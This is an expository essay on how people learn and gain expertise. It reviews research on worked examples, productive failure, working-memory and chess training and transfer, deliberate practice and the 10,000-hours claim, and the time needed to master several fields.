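A novice solving a problem alone can't tell whether her steps lead anywhere until she reaches the answer. If she has the solution, she can study one step and ignore the rest. Sweller therefore expected novices to learn more from reading solutions than from solving the same problems, although many prominent educators at the time favoured practice.

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reprints a typical worked example. A box holds three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting any back. What is the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one? The chance of drawing red first is 3/5. Four balls remain, two of them white, so the chance of drawing white next is 2/4. The answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

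In 1985, Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this idea by having some algebra students study worked examples while others solved equivalent problems. According to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*, the students who studied examples later solved similar problems in about half the time and made a fifth as many errors. They had no such advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra as a limited number of schemas, and may draw general rules from them only after a lot of practice with a wider range of problems.

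Worked examples don't always help. In 1988 Tarmizi and Sweller gave students six pairs of problems in circle geometry, with the first problem of each pair already solved. These students did no better than others who solved all the problems, and they were slower on the test. The examples separated the diagram from the written explanation. When Tarmizi and Sweller put the explanation on the diagram, students learned more from the examples than from solving problems. For a similar geometry problem, Chen and colleagues estimate that a student has to deal with about eight elements in the separate layout and two in the combined one.

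Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, combined 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. On average, students who had worked examples scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than students who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with examples would outscore about 68% of those without. Examples helped less when teachers also prompted students to explain the steps to themselves, perhaps because the prompts took up working memory that students needed for the example. But *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) reports that when examples contained a deliberate mistake, students learned more if they received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves.

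How much worked examples help depends on what the comparison group does. In a geometry experiment described in MIT Teaching + Learning Lab's *Worked Examples*, students in the comparison group could read the solution after trying each problem. Those who read the solutions from the start still finished sooner and did better. But when the comparison group has a good tutor, examples seem mainly to save time. Wagner and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared examples with a computer tutor that helps students as they work. Students who alternated between examples and the tutor finished the problems in 26% less time than those who used only the tutor, but became no more skilled.

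### When help gets in the way

Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes how teaching techniques that reduce the load on beginners can lose their value for more knowledgeable learners, and even hinder them. The usual account is that learners who already have a schema for the material must still read explanations they don't need and match them to what they know, which takes up working memory.

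In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 60 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with less. This reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

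The "experts" in these studies usually have far less expertise than chess masters. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) made "experts" of some of its 93 students by giving them a better introduction to statistics, with extra examples and illustrations. Additional explanations then affected the two groups differently when they had to apply what they had learned, but not when they had to remember it. If one improved text can change how useful an explanation is, a difference of several years in a field should matter at least as much, but few of these studies can test that.

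Working memory may not fully explain the reversal. Learning and the Brain also mentions motivation, since people who know a subject may dislike being led through it step by step. Boredom and overload would lower test scores in much the same way.

Knowing more doesn't guarantee faster learning either. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues combined 8,776 effect sizes in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*. People who knew more before a period of learning usually knew more afterwards (correlation .534), but their prior knowledge hardly predicted how much they gained (correlation −.059). This doesn't fit well with the idea that learning speeds up as chunks accumulate. One possible reason is that teachers aim many lessons at beginners, which would leave more advanced students unable to use much of what they know.

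### Problems first, explanation later

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, argues that students often learn more if they try a problem before being taught how to solve it. He calls this productive failure, because the students nearly always fail at first. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a 2012 experiment with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. The students saw how many goals each of three footballers had scored every year for 20 years, and had to invent a formula to show which player was the most consistent.

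Students can't tell the three players apart by mean or range, because all three average 14 goals a year and range from 9 to 19. They have to notice how far each year's total lies from the average, which the standard deviation measures. It is about 2.4 for the most consistent player, and 2.6 and 3.4 for the others.

One set of classes spent 40 minutes on this problem without help. The groups produced about six solutions each, but none found the standard deviation. Their teacher then compared their attempts and taught the correct formula. In the other classes, the same teacher taught the formula through worked examples before students tried the problem. On a test the next day, both sets calculated standard deviations about equally well. The students who had tried the problem first were better at explaining why the formula has its form and at adapting it to a new kind of problem. The researchers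 compared whole classes, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

A later meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur covered 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Problem-first teaching improved understanding and the ability to handle new problems by 0.36 standard deviations, and by up to 0.58 when teachers followed Kapur's design closely. It did not improve calculation, and it worked better from secondary school onwards. Kapur has done much of this research, and FORRT's *Productive failure in mathematical problem solving*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one replication of an early study, also by Kapur.

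Both sides agree that students need a clear explanation but disagree about when to give it. Kapur objects that many worked-example studies used weak comparison groups, in which students solved problems without guidance and never received a proper explanation afterwards. Supporters of cognitive load theory reply that some problem-first studies gave their groups different materials or teachers. They also point to an experiment by Greg Ashman and colleagues, who taught fifth-grade students about energy efficiency. When the material was complex, students who received the explanation first did better on both familiar and new problems. When it was simpler, they did better only on the familiar ones.

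He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025), in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, tested the order of instruction and problem-solving with the same materials at two levels of prior knowledge. They randomly assigned students to watch 26 minutes of instructional videos on noncovalent interactions, the attractions that help proteins keep their shape, and then try a problem, or to try the problem before watching the videos.

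| Students | Explanation first, score out of 24 | Problem first, score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 367 in introductory biology | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 138 in biochemistry, who knew more about the topic | 10.7 | 9.5 |

These scores are for problems like the ones the students had practised. On less familiar problems, the order made no significant difference in either experiment. Cognitive load theory would most naturally predict that beginners need the explanation first and that better-prepared students can do without it, which is the opposite of what happened. Productive failure predicts that both groups will do better with the problem first, which was true only of the beginners.

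He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students thought they already understood the topic and so gave superficial answers, without noticing what they didn't know. Beginners may also have paid less attention to videos they had to watch at home. The order accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 3% in the second, and all four groups scored less than half marks. The quality of the explanation probably matters more than its timing.

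### Whether anyone can measure the load

Researchers can't directly count the elements in a student's working memory, so they often infer the load from test scores. This becomes circular if they explain low scores by overload and then use the same scores as evidence of overload. The biochemistry result shows how easily this can happen. He and colleagues had taken cognitive load theory to predict that these students would benefit less from having the explanation first. When the students benefited more, the researchers noted that the students' test scores were still low, concluded that they were still novices on this topic, and counted the result in the theory's favour. They may be right, but the same scores could also have fitted the theory if the students had benefited less.

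Many researchers also ask students to rate their mental effort, often on a nine-point scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992. A single rating does not show how much of that effort went into understanding the material and how much into coping with a bad layout. Students may also judge their effort by how well they think they did, and those who misunderstood a lesson may report that it was easy.

Sweller and his colleagues recommend estimating element interactivity from the material and what students already know, independently of their final test scores. Sweller and Paul Chandler counted interacting elements this way in 1994, when they taught people to use computer programs. Changes in layout made a large difference when many elements interacted and none when few did, which is much better evidence for the theory than an explanation invented after the results.

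The counts are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues count 15 elements in solving 3x = 9, which is the number of symbols in the three lines of the solution. They count 28 for a/b = c because they include the reason for each step, whereas counting only symbols would give 16. They accept that the numbers are estimates, but argue that precision doesn't matter in most experiments because the materials compared are so different. That is reasonable for comparing chemical symbols with equations, but the theory is then little help in predicting which of two competent explanations of the same argument is easier to follow.

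### What an explanation costs its readers

An electronics textbook might say that V/R = I, so V = IR. This is the equation a/b = c with different letters, and an engineer understands it at a glance. A pupil who has just started algebra needs the missing line and the reason for it. If the author includes both, the engineer has to read steps she does not need. The author could put the extra steps in an optional box, but a beginner does not always know which steps she is missing, and the biochemistry students may not have known either.

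The effort needed to follow an explanation depends on which chunks and schemas its reader already has, so no single version suits everyone. The experiments support this claim much better than they support any particular teaching method. Most of them lasted hours or weeks and used school or undergraduate material, so they can't show how the effort of following an argument grows at the edge of a research field.

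Good writing can remove extraneous load, but the intrinsic load remains until the reader learns the component ideas. Someone who doesn't know what voltage and resistance are will not understand V = IR from a better layout or an extra line of algebra. An author can teach the missing ideas first, or leave out the hard part, so that the reader understands something simpler than the original. If an argument depends on ten ideas that are new to the reader, and each takes a week to learn, the reader will need about ten weeks to understand even the clearest explanation.

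## Does training in one thing help with another?

People would learn a new subject faster if studying another had made its ideas easier to learn, and faster still if study could enlarge working memory itself. Psychologists test both possibilities by training people on one task and measuring them on others. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, use the term near transfer when a skill carries over to a closely related field, as when studying algebra helps with geometry, and far transfer when the fields are only loosely connected, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese.

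In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that how much training in one task helps with another depends on how much the two have in common. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that learning analytic geometry should help a student with calculus, but learning Latin sentence structure should not. If Thorndike and Woodworth were right, expertise in one field raises the limit on what a person can understand only in that field and closely related ones. If there is an exception, it is most likely to be working memory training, because nearly all difficult thinking uses working memory.

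### Why the comparison group matters

People often do better on a test the second time they take it, so a trial needs a control group that takes the tests without the training. A passive control group only takes the tests. But after weeks of demanding exercises, trainees may expect to improve and may try harder on the final test. An active control group therefore spends the same time on an equally demanding activity that leaves out the part of the training being tested.

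Suppose trainees gain five points on a reasoning test, people who only take the test twice gain two, and people who spend the same weeks on a different demanding task gain five. The training seems to add three points compared with the passive group, but adds none compared with the active group.

*Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 studies of healthy older adults from 2016 to 2018. Nine of the ten studies without an active control group reported a significant benefit. Seven of the nine with an active control group reported a benefit, but only one of the seven reported a benefit for far transfer.

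Researchers disagree about whether the choice of control group matters. Jacky Au and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. They estimate that working-memory training has a placebo effect of at most 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations on far-transfer tests, and they found no placebo effect for video games.

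Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. A laboratory in Padua reported much larger benefits from one kind of memory training than other laboratories did, but its control groups often just filled in biographical questionnaires. A study that compared the same training with a demanding visual search task found small near transfer and no far transfer. The "active" controls in *Short- and long-term cognitive and electrophysiological effects* (2025), a pilot study of older adults, also filled in a questionnaire, this one about their own memories.

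### Training working memory

The best-known training task is the dual n-back. Every three seconds, a square appears somewhere on a screen while a voice reads out a letter. At n = 2, the player presses one key if the square is where it was two turns earlier and another if the letter is the same as two turns earlier. The program raises n when the player does well and lowers it when they do badly.

Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had young adults practise this for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) reported that trainees improved on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and that more training brought more improvement. The difference between the trained and untrained groups was modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation in scores according to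 *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023).

Researchers had good reason to hope for this result. Halford, Cowan and Glenda Andrews had argued that holding items in mind and relating them to one another draw on the same limited attention. If training raised that limit, people might be able to relate more variables at once, whatever the subject.

Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, found several problems with the 2008 result. It came from pooling four small experiments, with as few as seven people in a group, that used two different intelligence tests and different time limits. Only two of the four showed the effect, and the main comparison was with people who had no training. Redick and colleagues ran their own trial with 73 young adults. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another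 did 20 sessions of searching for a letter F among similar shapes, which also got harder as they improved, and a third did no training. The trainees improved at their own tasks but showed no benefit on 17 other tests of reasoning, multitasking, working memory, knowledge and speed.

In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (Thompson, Waskom and colleagues, 2013), 20 people did 20 sessions of dual n-back, 19 did 20 sessions of tracking moving objects, and another 19 did no training.

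| Test | Dual n-back group, before and after | Tracking group, before and after | Untrained group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual n-back accuracy (0 is chance) | 1.09, 2.60 | 1.14, 1.38 | 1.15, 1.41 |
| Speed of objects tracked | 6.3, 7.2 | 6.8, 14.3 | 6.1, 6.4 |
| Remembering items while checking sums | 47.4, 58.5 | 47.0, 51.7 | 51.6, 60.1 |
| Reasoning about patterns (out of 17) | 13.3, 13.2 | 13.6, 13.3 | 13.3, 12.7 |

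Each kind of training roughly doubled the score on its own task but did not improve the score on the other. In the third row, the n-back group gained 11 points on a memory test it had not practised, but the untrained group gained 8.5, and the difference between the gains was not significant. Without a control group, the 11-point gain could easily have been mistaken for an effect of training.

### Combining the trials

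Neither failed replication is decisive, because trials this small can detect only large effects. Sala and colleagues found a median of about 20 people per group in this literature, but a trial would need about 175 per group to reliably detect a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. Small samples also weaken the positive results, since a small trial usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the benefit.

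Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence* (2016). Trainees improved on other working-memory tasks straight after training. Compared with active control groups, they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in these abilities, which is hard to explain if training improves them by improving working memory.

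Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017), in *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, report that in the same analysis, training improved adults' nonverbal reasoning by 0.20 standard deviations compared with untreated groups and 0.10 compared with treated ones. In studies with treated controls and at least 20 people in each group, the benefit was 0.01. In four of the five studies with the largest benefits, the control group's scores fell by more than the trained group's rose. Clark and colleagues also found no transfer in their own trial of six weeks of online training, with 76 people in three groups.

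Sala and colleagues then combined 14 meta-analyses with nearly 22,000 participants, including trials of chess, music and video games. The figures below, from Gobet and Sala, show the benefits on far-transfer tests, in standard deviations. The last column includes only comparisons with active control groups and corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

| Training | All control groups, uncorrected | Active controls, corrected |
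|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 (25 samples) | 0.01 (15 samples) |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 (44) | 0.00 (27) |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 (32) | 0.01 (16) |
| Music, children | 0.19 (36) | −0.02 (17) |
| Chess, children | 0.13 (9) | 0.01 (3) |
| Video games that involve exercise, older adults | 0.15 (11) | −0.02 (8) |

After these corrections, working-memory training still improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by 0.19 standard deviations overall, with the largest benefit in typically developing children. Capacity may have grown slightly, or people may have learned methods that suit several memory tasks. Methods alone can raise a score, as they did for Steve Faloon, whose digit span grew while his letter span stayed ordinary.

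Supporters of training often reply that some people may benefit even if the average effect is zero. Gobet and Sala answer that the training would then have to harm others, and that results vary between studies no more than expected by chance. This consistency rules out large benefits for a big minority, but a small benefit for a few people would be very hard to detect.

The newest trials mostly agree. Sutton, Catling and colleagues (2025), in *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, had 103 people aged 60 to 84 use either a brain-training app or a website of card and board games for three months. The app users improved at the app's games, some of which were n-back tasks, but did no better than the other group on the researchers' own n-back test or any other measure. *Working memory strategies in children aged 7–10 years* (2026) describes a trial in which 201 Australian schoolchildren did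 two weeks of either memory training or creative activities. The training had no benefit immediately afterwards or six months later.

A more positive result comes from *Executive attention training effects in children aged 4 and 6 years* (2025). Four-year-olds who trained their attention rose from an average n-back level of 1.27 to 1.57, while an active control group stayed at about 1.15. Among six-year-olds, the control group improved too. Working memory and attention are closely related, so this may be nearer transfer than the title suggests. In *The Role of Inhibitory Control in Moderating Working Memory Training Transfer*, Pahor, Gomez and colleagues (2026) gave older adults 40 sessions of n-back training. Their gains on other memory tasks depended on how well they could ignore distractions before training. Jaeggi is a co-author, and the finding concerns near transfer, a more modest claim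 than the one from 2008.

### Chess and music lessons

Children who play chess or an instrument often do well at school, but ability and family background affect who takes lessons and who keeps them up. Trials that assign children to lessons avoid this problem. The table shows that the apparent benefits, 0.13 for chess and 0.19 for music, disappear in comparisons with active controls. The music result is based on 17 samples, but the chess result is based on only three, which is too few to settle the question alone.

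A large English trial by John Jerrim and colleagues tested whether learning chess helps children with their schoolwork. About 100 primary schools took part, and some of them gave a class of nine- and ten-year-olds a year of chess lessons. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had taken them did no better in mathematics, reading or science than pupils at the other schools. The other schools carried on as usual, which should have favoured chess if it affected the comparison at all.

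### The case for wider transfer

The strongest evidence that training in one thing helps with another comes from ordinary schooling. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points, or 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations. Some of the data came from laws that raised the school-leaving age, which kept pupils in school whether or not they were academically inclined.

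Schooling also lasts far longer than any training trial. Sutton and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which half of the studies gave participants 8 hours 20 minutes of training or less. A school year of 180 days with five hours of lessons a day is 900 hours. Far transfer may exist but take years to appear.

However, IQ tests contain many kinds of question, and school teaches vocabulary, arithmetic and the habit of sorting things into abstract categories. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about a thousand Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and more tests at about 70. Those with more education did better at 70 than their childhood scores predicted, but the results fitted gains in particular skills better than a gain in the general ability behind all of them. Schooling may therefore improve many separate skills through near transfer, which would still be very useful to someone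 trying to follow unfamiliar arguments.

Some rules also apply to many subjects. In the 1980s Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Even a short lesson made people more likely to use it on everyday problems, such as judging someone from a brief meeting. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett later found that two years of graduate study in psychology or medicine improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday matters, while two years of chemistry did not. The students had chosen their own subjects, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would give. The results suggest that people apply a rule to new material when their training has made them use it on messy cases.

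Experts who move to a neighbouring field also keep part of their advantage. Christian Schunn and John Anderson asked psychologists to design experiments about memory. Those who worked in other areas used many of the same general methods as the memory specialists but lacked some specific knowledge. Undergraduates often lacked the methods as well. In chess, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet compared players who specialised in different openings. On positions from their own opening, players did about as well as players one standard deviation stronger in general skill who specialised in other openings. Sala and colleagues cite this as evidence that skill drops even between parts of one field, though the players did not become novices outside their own openings.

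### How far a mathematician's skill reaches

Chess training probably improves all parts of a player's chess, though unevenly, and very little else. Mathematical training should help more widely, because other sciences use its methods directly. A mathematician who moves from geometry to probability can still use algebra, ways of constructing proofs and the habit of looking for counterexamples, but will have to learn the new field's standard results. Statistical training would help with some arguments in biology or law, but most of the rest would be new. Mathematicians who learn other subjects unusually fast may have been fast learners before they studied mathematics, which is how Sala and colleagues explain people who excel in several fields.

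The best-supported finding is that weeks of working-memory training do not noticeably improve healthy people's reasoning. The evidence against a general benefit is weaker for chess lessons and weakest for long careers, because nobody can randomly assign people to twenty years of mathematics. Such a career might raise general ability as much as a year or two of schooling does, and none of the training trials would have detected it. But a few extra IQ points would not teach a geometer what biologists mean by "promoter" and "repressor", which are basic terms in arguments about gene regulation.

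## Career records: how long expertise takes and who reaches it

The best evidence on how long expertise takes comes from career records. In 1973 Simon and Chase noted that nobody had become a chess grandmaster "with less than about a decade's intense preparation". Psychologists now call this the ten-year rule. Simon and Chase also pointed out that most people take about ten years to learn as many words as a chess master knows patterns.

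Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, gathered evidence for the rule from other fields. John Hayes had found that composers studied music for an average of about 20 years before they wrote their first outstanding piece. Those who started after the age of ten took 21.5 years, compared with 16.5 years for those who started before six, so the wait was not just due to many composers starting as small children.

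Chess players who learned the rules after the age of 11 took an average of 11.7 years to earn their international title, while those who learned earlier took 16.5. On these averages, a child who learned at six would earn the title at 22 or 23, only about a year sooner than someone who learned at twelve.

Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues interviewed international-level performers in several fields about their childhoods. Most had begun by playing, then moved on to lessons and regular practice, and finally committed themselves full-time. Someone close to the child usually believed the child was special, although Bloom found no clear signs of unusual ability then. His interviews can't show how many other children had equally devoted parents and ten years of lessons but never became known. Simon, Chase and Hayes also started from people who had succeeded, so the ten-year rule describes how long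 successful people took and doesn't imply that ten years of practice will bring success.

### What "10,000 hours" did and did not claim

Ericsson and colleagues wanted to count hours of deliberate practice instead of years. They defined deliberate practice as effortful practice, with feedback, designed to improve a specific weakness. A batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game but several hundred in a practice session of the same length, and can use all the practice pitches to work on one fault.

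Ericsson and colleagues recruited 30 violin students in West Berlin. Ten were students whose professors thought they could become international soloists, ten were good students from the same department, and ten were training mainly as music teachers. The students estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. By the age of 18, the best group had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. The researchers concluded that practice could largely account for differences in performance, without any appeal to rare innate talent.

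The best group's average passed 10,000 hours at about the age of 20. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned this into a rule, calling 10,000 hours the magic number for expertise. But the figure was an average for ten students who were still training, and some had presumably practised less. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) rejected the idea of a magic number and suggested that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours. But Ericsson had contributed to the confusion by writing in the *Harvard Business Review* that even the most gifted performers need ten years, or 10,000 hours, before they win international competitions.

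The students also somewhat overestimated their practice. When they kept diaries for a week, they recorded 5.2 fewer hours than they had estimated for a typical week. The two better groups estimated 29.8 hours and recorded 24.3. If the best group overestimated their childhood practice in the same proportion, their total was about 6,000 hours rather than 7,410.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups.

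| Violinists | Hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In the Cleveland replication, the best violin students had practised no more than the good ones, whose totals ranged from 3,120 to 21,268 hours. Both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished students, so the replication supports the view that serious violinists need thousands of hours of practice, but not that hours separate the best from the good. With 13 students in each group, it could have missed a modest difference.

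### How much of the difference practice explains

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants in total, to measure how closely accumulated practice was related to skill. According to the corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), practice accounted for 14% of the differences in performance between people. It accounted for 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions is based on only seven results and 321 people.

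These percentages measure how well differences in practice predict differences in skill within a group. They don't mean that a chess player owes a quarter of her skill to practice, since without practice she would have almost none. If everyone in a group has practised about equally, practice predicts almost nothing, even though all of them needed it. This may be why practice accounted for only 1% of the differences in performance among elite athletes in a later analysis of sports.

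The estimate also depended on how hours were counted. In the original 2014 analysis, practice explained 20% of the differences in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12% when they used questionnaires, and 5% when people or computers logged practice at the time. Successful people may overestimate how much they practised, or interviewers may nudge them to do so. But the studies with logs may also have differed in other ways, such as the field or the length of time they covered, so 5% isn't necessarily more accurate.

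Ericsson objected that most of the 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice, which in his view requires a teacher who sets the tasks. He and Harwell kept only 14 results that met looser criteria and found that practice explained 29% of the differences in performance. The figure rose to 61% when they corrected for unreliable measurement. People who estimate their past practice twice give somewhat different answers, and such errors make any correlation look weaker than it is.

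Hambrick and colleagues replied that the size of this correction depends on how reliable the estimates are. Ericsson and Harwell had assumed a reliability of 0.6, though Ericsson had earlier put it at 0.7 to 0.8. With 0.8 for both practice and performance, the figure is 46%. Hambrick and colleagues also pointed out that Ericsson had rejected several of his own studies that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice, including one on darts and one on spelling contests. Their complaint about shifting definitions seems fair. On either side's figures, practice matters a great deal but leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained.

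The range of study hours among chess players supports the same point without a dispute over definitions. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked players in Buenos Aires how much they had studied, alone and with others. The fastest reached master level after 3,016 hours and the slowest after 23,608, nearly eight times as many. According to ChessBase's *Handedness, practice and talent in chess*, they also found that players must be playing seriously by age 12 to become at least an international master, one title below grandmaster. Burgoyne and colleagues (2019) found that an earlier serious start went with a slightly higher peak rating, even among players with equal experience. Formal instruction did not make study more effective.

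Practice and skill can also go together because people tend to give up what they do badly. In a large study of twins, genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much people had practised music. Hours of practice therefore partly reflect the talent that researchers hope to compare them with.

### Whether ability still matters after years of practice

If chunks and templates let experts overcome the limits of working memory, people with small and large capacities should perform more alike as they gain experience. Ericsson predicted a similar convergence for general cognitive ability, arguing that beginners depend on it but experts rely on the mental structures they have built.

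Hambrick and colleagues searched about 1,300 articles for tests of this idea in games, music, sport, science, medicine and aviation. They found 15 relevant studies, and only three gave it any support. Perhaps the strongest of the three was a meta-analysis of chess led by Alexander Burgoyne, in which reasoning ability correlated .32 with chess rating among weaker players and .14 among stronger ones. But most of the weaker players were young and the stronger ones were adults, so age could explain the difference.

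In job records for 10,088 American military personnel in 31 jobs, the correlation between ability and hands-on performance fell from .34 to .21 over the first couple of years of service, then stayed about the same. Experience narrowed the performance gap between people of higher and lower ability but did not close it. These jobs are not much like research mathematics, and few of the people in them had practised for a decade.

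Elizabeth Meinz and Hambrick tested the role of working memory directly in 2010, using piano sight-reading, the skill of playing a piece from the page without preparing it. A pianist has to hold the next few notes in mind while playing the current ones. Practice accounted for nearly half of the differences in skill between players, who ranged from novices to experts. Working memory capacity added a smaller amount, and its effect was no weaker among those who had practised more. Sight-reading may be an unusually demanding case, since the pianist can't stop to think as a reader of a proof can.

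Other evidence suggests a smaller role for ability. The Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice* reports that only one of several studies found adults with higher IQs to be better at chess. Ericsson and colleagues noted in 1993 that, among scientists, engineers and doctors who had completed their training, ability tests correlated only about .2 with success. However, these people had all passed the same kinds of exam, and most people with low scores had already been filtered out. Ability could therefore still have a large effect on who completes the training, even if it correlates only weakly with success afterward.

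### Early stars and later champions

Early ability and early practice do not fully determine who becomes a top performer as an adult. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed records of 34,839 top performers in sport, science, music and chess. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90% different people. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not done so as juniors.

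Athletes who competed internationally as juniors were about 49 times as likely as other young athletes to do so as adults. But they are such a small group that most adult champions were not among them.

The comparisons between the very best and those just below them are more surprising. World top-three chess players peaked 48 rating points above players ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14. Fewer of them had become grandmasters by that age. (Under the ten-year rule, a grandmaster at 14 would have had to start preparing seriously at about four.) Nobel laureates took longer to get their first professorship, and had worked in more disciplines, than winners of Germany's highest science award who never won a Nobel Prize. Similarly, operas were more successful when their composers had written more works across all genres, and less successful when their composers had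 written more operas of the same type.

Güllich and colleagues argue that these differences can't be a statistical artefact, because the similarity of people at the top would weaken the link between early and late performance but not reverse it. This argument is good if researchers choose people by peak performance alone. It is weaker for Nobel nominees, because an impressive early career may help a scientist get nominated. Scientists without one would need stronger later work to be nominated, which could make slow starters look better than they are. The chess comparison includes only 24 players.

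A broad early career might help because people learn skills that carry over to other fields, because they try several fields and find one that suits them, or because they avoid burning out. These career records can't separate the three explanations. Only the first would help someone follow arguments in many subjects, and the training trials give little reason to expect much carryover between distant fields.

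### The burden of knowledge

Scientists have more to learn than their predecessors did, because every discovery adds to what the next generation must know. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that people can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field, and that both reduce what one person can achieve alone, so they have to work in teams.

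In a large set of data on inventors, Jones found that, over time, inventors made their first invention at an older age, specialised more, and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were also more specialised and more likely to work in teams. But they were hardly any older at their first invention than those in other fields, which Jones found surprising. One possible explanation is that people will delay starting a career for only so long, so those who enter fields with more to learn master a smaller part of them.

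Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that great innovators now start producing later in life and don't make up for the delay by producing more after early middle age. Jones, Reedy and Weinberg (2014), in *Age and scientific genius*, concluded from a review that the average age of great scientific contributions has risen substantially since the early twentieth century, though some scientists still make them when very young.

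Knowledge may not be the only cause of the shift in young scientists' output. The shift closely follows the age at which they finish their doctorates, but doctorates can also get longer because universities demand more papers or because jobs are scarce. The rise in specialisation and teamwork is harder to explain that way, and it matters more for understanding because a team can produce a result that draws on five specialities without any member being able to follow all of it.

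### A lifetime budget

A rough estimate of lifetime study hours helps show how many fields one person could master. Ericsson and colleagues reviewed training studies in which people gained less from each hour of daily practice after the second and essentially nothing after the fourth. Many novelists also stop writing after about four hours a day. Someone who studies for four hours a day, five days a week, 48 weeks a year would accumulate 960 hours a year, or 43,200 hours between the ages of 20 and 65.

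| Hours to master one field | Where the figure comes from | Years for one field | Fields in a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,016 | Fastest chess master in Buenos Aires | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | Average for the best Berlin violinists at about 20 | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| 23,608 | Slowest chess master in Buenos Aires | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| 25,000 | Ericsson's estimate for winners of piano competitions | 26.0 | 1.7 |

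Studying every day of the year would raise the total by about half, to 65,700 hours. Neither total includes time for teaching, meetings or the research itself, although a person also learns something from those. The budget also assumes that skills last. Someone who spent ten years on each of four fields would be over 60 by the end and would not have practised the first for about 30 years. Dario Donatelli lost nearly all of his digit span over about 30 years without practice.

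Transfer between related fields would let a person learn more subjects in one career. At 10,000 hours per subject, preparing for an argument that draws on six subjects would take 60,000 hours, which is more than the whole career. If learning the first subject halved the time needed for each of the others, the preparation would take 35,000 hours, or about 36 years. Six branches of mathematics might overlap that much, but geometry, gene regulation and contract law almost certainly don't.

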